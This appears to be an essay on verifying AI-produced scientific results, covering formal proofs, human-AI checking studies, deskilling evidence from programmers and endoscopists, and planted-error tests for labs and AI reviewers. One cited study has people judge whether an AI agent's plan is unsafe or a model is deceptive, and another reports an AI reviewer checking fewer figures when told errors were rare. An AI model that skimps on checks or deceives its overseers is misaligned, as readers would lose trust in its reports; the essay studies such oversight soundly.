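Lean can check whether a theorem follows from its definitions, but not whether those definitions fit the physical system. A correct theorem about kinetic energy defined as ½mv² would still give wrong results if applied to an electron near the speed of light, where that definition no longer holds.

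Physicists can test a definition by proving statements that it should satisfy, such as known special cases, symmetries and limits. For example, the rate of change of kinetic energy with velocity should equal the momentum, mv. The correct definition, ½mv², passes this test, but mv² fails because it gives 2mv. AI systems are good at producing tests like this. They also produce theorems that are named after a physical law but prove nothing, because the law was already part of the definition. Lean accepts these theorems, although they are another case of circular self-verification.

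Formalisation has exposed an error that people had missed. A widely cited 2006 paper gave a condition for the stability of a theory with two Higgs fields. Tooby-Smith formalised the work and found that the condition did not cover a marginal case.

The main practical danger is the volume of AI output. Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI is better at writing proofs than at choosing definitions, and warn that users stop asking what the definitions mean once the code compiles. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but few people need to read them because the theorem itself is one line about whole numbers. A physics result may depend on many definitions, and someone has to read all of them.

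### When AI helps a person check

Many checkers will want to use an AI system as an assistant but make the final decision themselves. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using 35,613 judgements by 416 people. The tasks included judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive and whether a factual claim was correct, but not checking scientific results. Three people answered each of 3,957 questions, and the study used their most common answer.

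Without help, people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

Some people then saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a reason. Others worked with Gemini, which split the question into smaller ones and answered many of them.

| | Alone | With Sonnet's three answers | Alone | With Gemini's smaller questions |
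|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

With Gemini's help, people corrected the model less often even though their overall accuracy rose. Out of 100 questions, Gemini got about 37 wrong. With its help, people corrected about five fewer of those errors but answered about seven more of the other 63 questions correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a misleading measure of how well people check, because a checker's job is to catch the 37 errors.

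Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons, so the help may not account for the whole difference. The participants also came from an online platform, and specialists may be harder to sway. Still, the pattern is consistent with anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement first, and cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more sensibly when it supplied evidence without a verdict. For a scientific result, that would mean asking the assistant to count the rows or work through the algebra of a limit, not to judge whether the result is right.

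### Sorting the checks

Three questions help to decide which checks to delegate.

**If someone can state a check exactly, rule-based software may be able to do it.** *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that looks for faults in manuscripts. It caught 67 of the 68 broken citations and cross-references its developers had planted, with no false alarms. Its full set of checks, which included looking up references by title, did far worse. Another AI judged 379 of the top findings from that set and considered 14% true and 60% false. *Artificial Intelligence as a Safeguard for Clinical Scientific Integrity* recommends rule-based software for narrow tasks such as arithmetic. Such software would have caught the misplaced zero in the kitchenware study.

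**Does the AI have the information it needs?** An AI can find a contradiction between an abstract and a table by reading the paper. Only an agent that could open the released model's files could see that 6.31% of its parameters had been trained. An AI can't find a loose cable from files alone.

**Would its errors be independent of the first AI's?** Models share many errors, as the attempts at independent recomputation showed. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. A person can therefore catch errors that a second model misses, even when the person is no more accurate overall.

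| Check | Exact? | Information available? | Errors independent? | Sensible division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Yes | Yes, if the formula or code states them | Yes, if ordinary software does the bookkeeping | Software checks; a person confirms the stated units |
| Limits and conservation laws | Yes, once someone has chosen them | Mostly | Partly, since both models may recall the same textbook | A specialist lists the cases; AI works them out |
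| Rough size | Partly | Usually | Only if the AI hasn't seen the result | A person guesses first, then compares with AI |
| Effect size | Partly | Yes for published effects, less so for the mechanism | Partly | AI forecasts a range; a person questions the mechanism |
| Look of the data | Yes for known signs | Only with the raw files | Yes for fixed tests | Software runs the tests; a person looks at the plots |
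| Code | Partly | Yes, with the code and logs | Weakly, if the same model wrote it | Another model reads it all; a person asks about constants and exclusions |
| Recomputation | Yes, once someone has chosen the route | Usually | Depends on the route | A person picks a different method; AI carries it out in a new session |
| Apparatus | Only for known faults | Rarely | Hard to tell without the information | People who know the instrument |

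Most rows combine a choice made by a person with work done by a machine. The work takes most of the time, so delegating it saves a lot even if people still make every choice.

### What remains for people

Someone who expects humans to end up with no part in checking can point out that most entries in the table are temporary. A laboratory could give an AI system the missing information by logging its cables, temperatures and kitchen ovens. Models have learned harder skills than choosing a limit. Human checks may also start to do harm, because if a model is right often enough, a person who overrules it will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. When specialists and GPT-6 Astra disagreed about calculations in theoretical physics, several of the errors were the specialists'.

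On the other side, the physicist Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, grants that models have nearly mastered well-posed problems but argues that the hardest part of physics is mostly deciding which calculations matter. Schwartz's project supports this, since Claude could run each standard check in minutes but hadn't known which ones to run. The many failures for weak rigour in *FrontierPhysics* also support it. But the argument depends on models' current abilities, so better models could overturn it. A fair test would give an AI system wrong results without hinting at the fault, and count how often it picks a check that exposes the error.

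The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, holds that AI agents can't be morally responsible for their contributions, so the scientists who use them must oversee them, disclose their use and answer questions about the work. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI reviews can improve papers but wants an accountable editor to decide what to publish.

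It could make the responsibility nominal, though. A scientist can sign a paper without understanding how anyone checked it, and readers will then know whom to blame if it is wrong. But the oversight Pennock asks for requires the scientist to be able to tell a good check from a meaningless one.

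## Which checking skills get the least practice under heavy AI use

Scientists mostly learn to tell a good check from a meaningless one by doing research. Someone who has spent a week hunting for a missing minus sign remembers which test exposed it. Scientists don't get that practice when an AI system does the derivation and the debugging.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in automated industrial plants. The operator has to take over when the machine fails, but the better the machine is, the less practice the operator gets. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They mostly treat oversight skills as a group, but heavy AI use probably affects some kinds of checking more than others.

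### Three questions about each skill

A skill loses the most practice when people used to exercise it while doing other work that AI now does. That practice matters because few people check things unprompted, as the studies of physics students found. Whether anyone notices that the skill is missing also matters, because people who notice can do something about it.

The table lists the skills most at risk first. Its answers and order are inferences, because no study seems to have compared these skills with one another. Only the row on code is based on anything close to a direct test.

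| Skill | Practised as a by-product? | Does AI now do that work? | Does anyone notice its absence? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data inspection | Yes, while cleaning data by hand | Yes | Rarely, because the averages look normal | Inference; the nearest studies, in medicine, conflict |
| Code reading, especially finding faults | Yes, while debugging one's own programs | Yes | Rarely, if the code runs and the tests pass | One small randomised trial |
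| Recomputation | Yes, because deriving the result was the work | Yes, for closed calculations | Only on trying it unaided | Inference, with some support from physics students |
| Estimation | Partly, from handling numbers at every step | Yes | Rarely, because someone with no expectation is never surprised | Inference |
| Limiting cases | A little | Partly, once someone has chosen the limit | Rarely | Inference |
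| Effect plausibility | A little, from reading and running studies | Partly | Rarely | Inference |
| Units | Yes, in every hand calculation | Yes | Often, if software checks the units | Inference |
| Apparatus knowledge | Yes, while building and repairing instruments | Seldom | Sometimes, when an instrument misbehaves | Inference |

Data inspection ranks first for lost practice because scientists used to do it mostly as a side effect of other work. Someone who cleans a spreadsheet by hand sees the odd values without looking for them. When an agent loads the file, drops the incomplete rows and reports a difference, the scientist may never open the file. Faulty code sometimes crashes, but a table that lists 50 patients twice produces no error message. Someone who gives more weight to measured evidence could reasonably rank code checking first.

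Scientists have little reason to recompute a result unaided when another model can do a second calculation in minutes, though those who try soon find out whether they still can. Estimation also gets less practice, because they now see the answer before they have had to think about its size.

Checking limiting cases and judging effect plausibility are lower in the table because heavy AI use reduces practice in them less. Students rarely checked limits before they had AI, and readers of unreplicated studies never got much feedback on which effects were real. People also still choose the limits themselves much of the time. These skills may be weak, but heavy AI use probably isn't the main reason.

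Practice in checking units has probably fallen as much as practice with data, but the loss matters less because people can relearn the rules in an afternoon and ordinary software can apply them.

Knowledge of the apparatus loses the least practice to AI only among people who run instruments. Most of them still connect the cables and prepare the samples themselves. Someone who receives only data files gets no such practice, with or without AI, and robotic laboratories could put more scientists in that position.

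### Programmers learning a new library

The evidence on code comes from a trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

In Anthropic's summary of the trial, the programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points rather than 17, so one of these figures must be slightly off. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

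The gap is 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. A 20-person pilot study had found a very large gap of 1.7. Shen and Tamkin sensibly assumed this was an overestimate and planned the main trial around an effect half that size.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing faults) and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. A plausible explanation is that both groups had code to read, while the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. They met about three errors each, compared with one in the AI group, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. This is why the table singles out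 finding faults.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as the programmers without AI. The four who repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or verify their code averaged 24%, the lowest score of any group, and took the longest. People who were already struggling may have leaned on the assistant more, so this doesn't prove that delegating the checks caused the low scores.

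The trial has other limits as evidence about scientists. Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would have remembered or learned over months. The assistant was GPT-4o, used through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin didn't test agents, but they reasonably expect the loss to be larger with them, because writing a question takes some thought and an agent needs fewer questions.

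### Endoscopists working without AI

The closest evidence on data inspection comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Like a scientist looking through raw data, the doctor has to spot an adenoma in a stream of images.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically, but only on some days.

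In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

But other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed and the patients different. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The centre with the highest detection rate beforehand, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, as one would expect if that rate had been partly luck.

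When the doctors used AI during colonoscopies, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was fewer than they had found unaided a few months earlier, even though AI typically raises detection by about 8 percentage points in randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors' own performance had fallen so far that AI made up only part of the loss. The figures would look the same if the new workload or the new patients had lowered detection both with and without AI.

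Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Venet Osmani, who doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

A Norwegian trial supports that suggestion. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

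| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Unaided detection afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds of detection, after relative to before (95% interval) | 0.70 (0.55–0.90) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| When the unaided colonoscopies took place | On days between those with AI | After AI had gone | After AI had gone |

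The interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors excludes a fall as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the difference in timing could explain this. Doctors may look less carefully while they are used to having help, then recover when the help goes away. That would be more a lapse of attention than a lost skill, but it could still matter to a scientist who lets an agent inspect most data sets and looks at only a few alone.

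The Norwegian results are less reassuring about the less experienced doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. These doctors had also gained well over a year of extra experience by then, which might normally improve detection. AI could therefore have prevented some learning even if their detection rate stayed the same.

News coverage has made the evidence sound firmer than it is. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), first published in Nature in June, describes the Polish study and the programming trial but not the Norwegian results, which had come out two weeks earlier. It also cites a survey in which 70% of US nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but their concern may not reflect what has happened to their skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning,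 treats the evidence on loss of unaided skill as only a signal because it rests on a single before-and-after study.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The doctors had a skill that they might lose, while the programmers were learning something new. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls the first problem deskilling, which happens when an expert stops practising, and the second never-skilling, which happens when a novice never becomes good.

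A clearer case of deskilling comes from accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo. But they had done those tasks before, so they could recognise what they had forgotten. A novice has no earlier skill level for comparison, and may take a series of projects finished without trouble as a sign of competence.

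For students, recomputation probably belongs at the top of the table, because so many other checks depend on being able to follow a derivation. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, for example, twenty trainee physics teachers in Uruguay tried to calculate the electric field of a charged rod and then read an AI system's solution. All the AI solutions were correct, but none of the trainees accepted one after a single reading.

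The eight students who had solved at least part of the problem checked the AI's signs, units and logic. The other twelve mostly couldn't follow the integrals, so they couldn't tell whether the steps were right. Before seeing the problem, students had listed sensible things to check, including the mathematics and whether the result was physically reasonable, but knowing what to check was evidently not enough to let them do it.

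*How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) found that many students gave real modelling and coding problems to AI, and that some didn't understand the programs they were building. It also found that many students limited their use of AI in order to learn more. The study didn't follow students over time to see whether their checking skills suffered. There appear to be very few comparable studies of working scientists, so most claims about them, including the ranking here, extrapolate from studies of other people.

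There are nevertheless good reasons to expect new researchers to get less practice. A common first project is to take a published calculation, change one of its assumptions and work out the new answer. Chandra and colleagues explain that this teaches a student the literature and the techniques, and sometimes yields an original result. They no longer consider such problems appropriate to assign to beginners now that agents can solve them for a few dollars, unless everyone understands that the only purpose is to work through the problem.

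Other fields face the same temptation. In The Infinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia*, an academic describes giving AI models nine research tasks that called for a new statistical method. The models took about 15 minutes per task and cost about $60 in total. The academic would have been impressed if a graduate student had produced any of the results in one or two months. A supervisor with a deadline therefore has a reason to give the work to AI models, even if they care about training students.

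In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) writes that he found his expertise "essential for evaluating" the accuracy of Claude's work. The project took two weeks instead of the usual year. Schwartz presumably built that expertise on student calculations much like this one. If professors give all such projects to AI, they will get their papers sooner, but it isn't clear how the next generation of checkers will develop the same expertise.

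### Whether reviewing is practice

AI may well give people more practice at checking. Someone who reviews an agent's work can see many kinds of errors across dozens of projects in a year, while a graduate student who spends that year on one calculation sees only the errors that arise in it. Manual work also includes a lot of typing, formatting and waiting, which don't teach checking.

The programming trial roughly indicates when this argument holds. Programmers without AI ran into three times as many errors as those with it in about the same time, so AI would have to make the work about three times faster before its users ran into as many errors per hour. AI saved almost no time in that trial, but Schwartz finished about 25 times faster than usual. At that speed, a reviewer could easily run into more errors than someone working by hand.

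Reviewers learn from an error only if they find it. A programmer whose code crashes knows at once that something is wrong, but a reviewer who overlooks a bad exclusion rule may never find out. Practice at reviewing seems to work when people get feedback about errors, as it did for the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study.

Reviewing also gives less practice as the AI improves. The strongest models now make very few errors in closed calculations, and people tend to miss errors that rare. Open-ended projects give much better practice for now, because most attempts at them still fail. A scientist who carefully reviews many of these might even become better at inspecting data, which would move that skill well down the table. Reading only the abstracts and looking at the final plots would teach very little.

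Some skills may no longer be worth keeping. Hardly any scientist can extract a square root by hand, and research hasn't suffered. It seems safe to give up a skill when something else does the job reliably and its failures are obvious. Checking units nearly meets that standard, at least where programs declare their units, but judging whether data look real does not, because a missed fabrication gives no sign that anything went wrong.

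That could change as models improve. Chua (2026), in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, describes a meeting where Schwartz and Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind disagreed about how far AI could advance physics. Ginsberg said a physicist's job was to ask good questions, but both predicted that AI might learn to do that too within a decade. An AI system that could ask good questions might also be good at choosing checks, so people would need that skill less.

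Mol (2026) argues in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* that society should keep training people to understand difficult answers even if computers produce all of them. Otherwise, Mol expects that a small educated elite will have powerful computers and hardly anyone will be able to verify what they say. That is a reason for many people to have these skills, but it doesn't settle which ones each person needs.

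### What would settle the ranking

The largest existing datasets, AI companies' records of millions of conversations, show people using the skills they have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records don't show whether anyone is forming new ones. Controlled experiments can, but they have been far smaller.

A useful experiment would randomly assign new graduate students to do some of their projects with AI and others without it, or to use AI heavily or lightly for a year. Everyone would then check a set of results without AI. Some results would contain planted errors, covering all eight kinds, and the rest would be correct, to measure false alarms. Retesting the students after several weeks without AI would help separate a lapse in effort from a lost skill. A separate group of experienced scientists would show whether the order differs for people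 who already had the skills.

Ranking the skills takes many more people than showing that one of them has declined. An experiment needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.4 standard deviations in one skill. To have the same chance of detecting that one skill falls by 0.2 standard deviations more than another, it needs nearly 400 in each group, assuming people's scores on the two skills have a correlation of 0.5. That is about fifteen times as many as Shen and Tamkin had.

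A smaller study could still test whether data inspection belongs at the top of the table. Data inspection would not belong there if heavy AI users spotted planted faults in raw data as often as light users did but had become much worse at estimating sizes.

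## Keeping the skills and testing whether one has them

A trial large enough to rank the skills may never happen, but a research group can start practising all of them now. The table lists six practices and roughly what each would require of a small group. Experiments support only the first two, and most of those experiments used tasks very different from research.

| Practice | Rough cost | Basis |
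|---|---|---|
| Write a prediction before opening the AI's answer | A few minutes per result | Randomised trials on other tasks, with mixed results |
| Search for planted errors | Most of a day per round | Visual search experiments; long use at airports |
| Derive one piece by hand | An hour to a day per project | Good sense, with weak support from programmers |
| Take turns attacking a result | A day or so per important result | Good sense, with a precedent in physics |
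| Spend time at the instrument | A day a month | Good sense |
| Log suspicions and how they turned out | Minutes per entry, plus some full checks | Good sense, with some support for feedback |

### Predicting before reading

A useful prediction is specific enough to be wrong. It might state, for example, the sign of an effect, its rough size or the shape of a curve. Writing it down before seeing the AI's result protects against anchoring. Researchers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept an AI's advice.

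Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, 27% if they had to take one of these steps first, and 49% if they had no AI. The steps also cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. Results didn't differ reliably among the three steps, so deciding first may be no better than waiting.

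People found the forcing designs more complex and liked them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale), though the difference in liking could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a group shouldn't choose its working methods by popularity alone.

A newer trial, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), tested the effect of order directly by asking trainee teachers how they would handle classroom situations. Some answered before reading an AI's recommendation and could then revise, while others read it first. Half the recommendations contained a deliberate error.

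| Recommendation | Right answers, deciding first | Right answers, reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The one-point loss in the second row could easily be due to chance. If the figures are accurate, deciding first improves overall accuracy only when more than about 6% of the AI's answers are wrong. With a system that is wrong 2% of the time, deciding first would lower accuracy by less than a point, but it may still be worthwhile if missed errors have serious consequences.

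*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) found that a chance to try first helped even when the advice was always right. People who could try two puzzles before consulting ChatGPT got 66.7% right, compared with 48.8% for those who had its help from the start. The first group also asked it for help about twice as often, perhaps because trying first showed them they were stuck.

Other results are less favourable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who used AI from the start did about as well as those who made their own diagnosis first, and sometimes better, but the comparison involved only eight doctors.

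People can also abandon a correct first answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes 46 doctors who answered questions alone and with a language model. When a doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The rate was 35% when the wrong advice came with a supporting citation and 92% when it came without one. A scientist whose prediction conflicts with the AI's answer should therefore read the cited source before giving up the prediction.

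### Doing part of the work

Deriving one piece of a result by hand is worth doing for the practice, which may have helped the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who fixed their own errors. It is a poor way to find errors, because if one step in 20 is wrong, a step chosen at random has only a 5% chance of being the wrong one. Choosing the piece at random stops people from always picking something easy. In a data analysis, the piece could be cleaning one file by hand, since people probably lose the most practice at inspecting data.

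Someone who normally sees only data files can spend a day at the instrument, running a blank and measuring a known sample. A colleague can also create a harmless fault, such as a loose connector, and ask them to find out why the readings changed. No trials seem to have tested whether such days make people better at spotting artifacts.

A group can ask one member to look for flaws in an important result, and rotate the job among its members. That person needs access to the data and code, and should get credit for a good check even if the result holds up. Rewarding only the discovery of flaws encourages false alarms. The nearest large-scale precedent comes from physicists who knew that the result they were checking might be fake.

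### Planted signals and planted weapons

The LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space. Before anyone had detected one directly, the two teams agreed to a test called blind injection. A few members could secretly add fake signals to the data, and a record of what they had added, if anything, would be kept in a sealed envelope.

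According to LIGO, a strong signal appeared on 16 September 2010, with the rising pitch expected when two dense stars or black holes spiral together. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the scientists called it the Big Dog. They knew it might be fake but treated it as real. They alerted telescope teams, calculated that noise would produce such a signal only about once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper reporting evidence for the first direct detection.

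In *Big Dig*, a co-chair of one review describes having to make sure the claims about the source were correct. A separate detection committee rechecked all the work, and the teams voted unanimously that the result was ready to announce. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope in front of 300 people and learned that the signal was fake.

The exercise tested whether the teams could find and vet a realistic signal, but not whether they would reject an instrument artifact, because the mistake here would have been to dismiss the signal.

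It also exposed errors by the people who had planted it. Their software used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error for one detector. These errors made a neutron star and a black hole look like two black holes, and put the source in the wrong part of the sky. Once the analysts allowed for them, they recovered the right values.

The test took about six months. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, a participant recalls swinging between exhilaration and exhaustion every day. Blind injections can also cast doubt on real signals. According to a later LIGO document, when the first real signal arrived in 2015, the team had to check that nobody had injected it by accident.

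Airports routinely test baggage screeners with software that adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this makes such targets less rare and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. At many airports, European Union rules require screeners with low scores to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

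Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted items. But when 51 of them rated a sample of the images, they judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items planted in open trays and 8% for items in bags. Since screeners recognise some of the fakes, the 88% figure may overstate the share of real weapons they would catch.

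Planted targets can also help people find the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, and put a T in either half or all of them, students found more of the other Ts without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. When the researchers planted only one of these letters, students got no better at finding the other. A group that plants only unit errors may therefore get no better at noticing duplicated data.

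### A test with 20 results

A small laboratory could run its own version like this:

1. Collect 20 AI-produced results with their data, code and logs, and have someone who won't take the test check them carefully.
2. Plant one error in each of six results, using a different type each time.
3. Carry each error through the text, tables and code output, and have a second person confirm that it really is an error.
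4. Tell readers that some results may be wrong, but not how many.
5. Ask readers to mark each result as sound or suspect and, for each suspect one, to name the error and its type.
6. Investigate every objection to a supposedly sound result before counting it as a false alarm, then give readers the answers.

| Type | Error to plant |
|---|---|
| Wrong size | Multiply a dose by ten wherever it appears |
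| Wrong units | Feed heights in inches to code that expects centimetres |
| Wrong structure | Replace a formula with one that has the same limits |
| Wrong data | Count filled-in values as measurements |
| Wrong apparatus | Subtract a blank run from a different instrument |
| Invented step | Delete the proof of a key step and call the step well known |

Luo and colleagues found that some faults don't show in the text, so readers need the code and logs. The errors planted in a test should also matter to the paper's conclusions. *FLAWS* (2025) describes planting errors that undermine a paper's main claims, because errors from a fixed list may have little to do with its argument.

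It is hard to judge in advance how difficult a planted error will be to find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors at three levels, from a flipped sign in a minor term to a formula with impossible dimensions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers, and the first set was so easy that AI models found nearly all of them. In the final set of 100, the best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The other seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. At least one of the six errors should therefore be an omission.

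A group can give the same test to the AI systems it uses as checkers. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same one-sentence prompt for checking astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Newer models have replaced both, but the gap is a good reason to test a checker before relying on it.

### Reading the score

Suppose a reader catches four of the six errors and wrongly objects to two of the 14 sound results. The hit rate is 67%, with a 95% interval of about 30% to 90%, and the false alarm rate is 14%, with an interval of about 4% to 40%. These intervals are too wide to tell whether the reader is excellent or poor.

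The false alarms show how much of the score might be luck. Someone who marked ten results at random would include at least four of the six wrong ones 31% of the time, compared with less than 4% for someone who marked only six at random. Requiring readers to name the error removes most of this luck.

One round has a single error of each type, so it can't show that someone is weak at, say, units. If the group repeats the test monthly with new results, the scores become more informative:

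| Errors caught | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 6, in one round | 30% to 90% |
| 8 of 12, for one type over a year | 39% to 86% |
| 48 of 72, for all types over a year | 55% to 76% |

The group can also record false alarms by type, using the error the reader thought they had found. At 20 minutes per result, each round takes a reader nearly seven hours. A quicker version hides one or two errors among the results people check anyway. It is also more realistic, because errors make up 30% of the formal test and people search harder when errors are common. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before any result leaves the group.

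Planted errors may still be easier to find than natural ones. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their planted errors may not match those that occur in real papers, and Litvak says the same. A group can partly address this by reusing errors it has found in its own AI-produced results, though these may also be easier to find than average because somebody has already found them.

### Whether teaching lasts

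Training seems to help people find errors, but perhaps only briefly. A Cochrane review of ten studies concluded that training may slightly improve peer reviewers' ability to detect errors. ASAPbio summarises a 2004 trial in which trained reviewers found more major errors than untrained ones, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, so they may have found more errors partly because they were more willing to object.

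No comparable trials seem to have tested whether teaching estimation helps scientists catch wrong results. Asking for a particular check may work better than a general course, since most physics students could check units when told to on an exam but seldom offered checks of their own.

### Keeping a log

A log of suspicions needs to record only the result, the suspected error, the check and the outcome. It should also include full checks of some randomly chosen results that looked fine, because without them a group can't estimate how many errors it is missing. Suppose a group handles 200 results in a year and finds errors in eight of the 20 that looked suspicious. It also checks 18 of the other 180 and finds one error. That suggests about ten errors among the 180, so the group's suspicions led it to eight of about 18 errors. The estimate is rough, because finding one error in 18 checks is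 compatible with anywhere from about 2 to 46 errors among the 180.

The log can also show when a group trusts an AI system too much. Lijo gave an AI reviewer briefs that each contained nine figures. When told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of what it really was, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when told the true rate. People may react less sharply, but they too need a realistic error rate to decide how much to check.

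A run of correct results is weaker evidence than it seems. After k fully checked results with no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/k).

For 30 results this is about 10%, and getting it down to 1% takes about 300 results. The count applies to only one kind of task, and a group should start a new count when it changes models.
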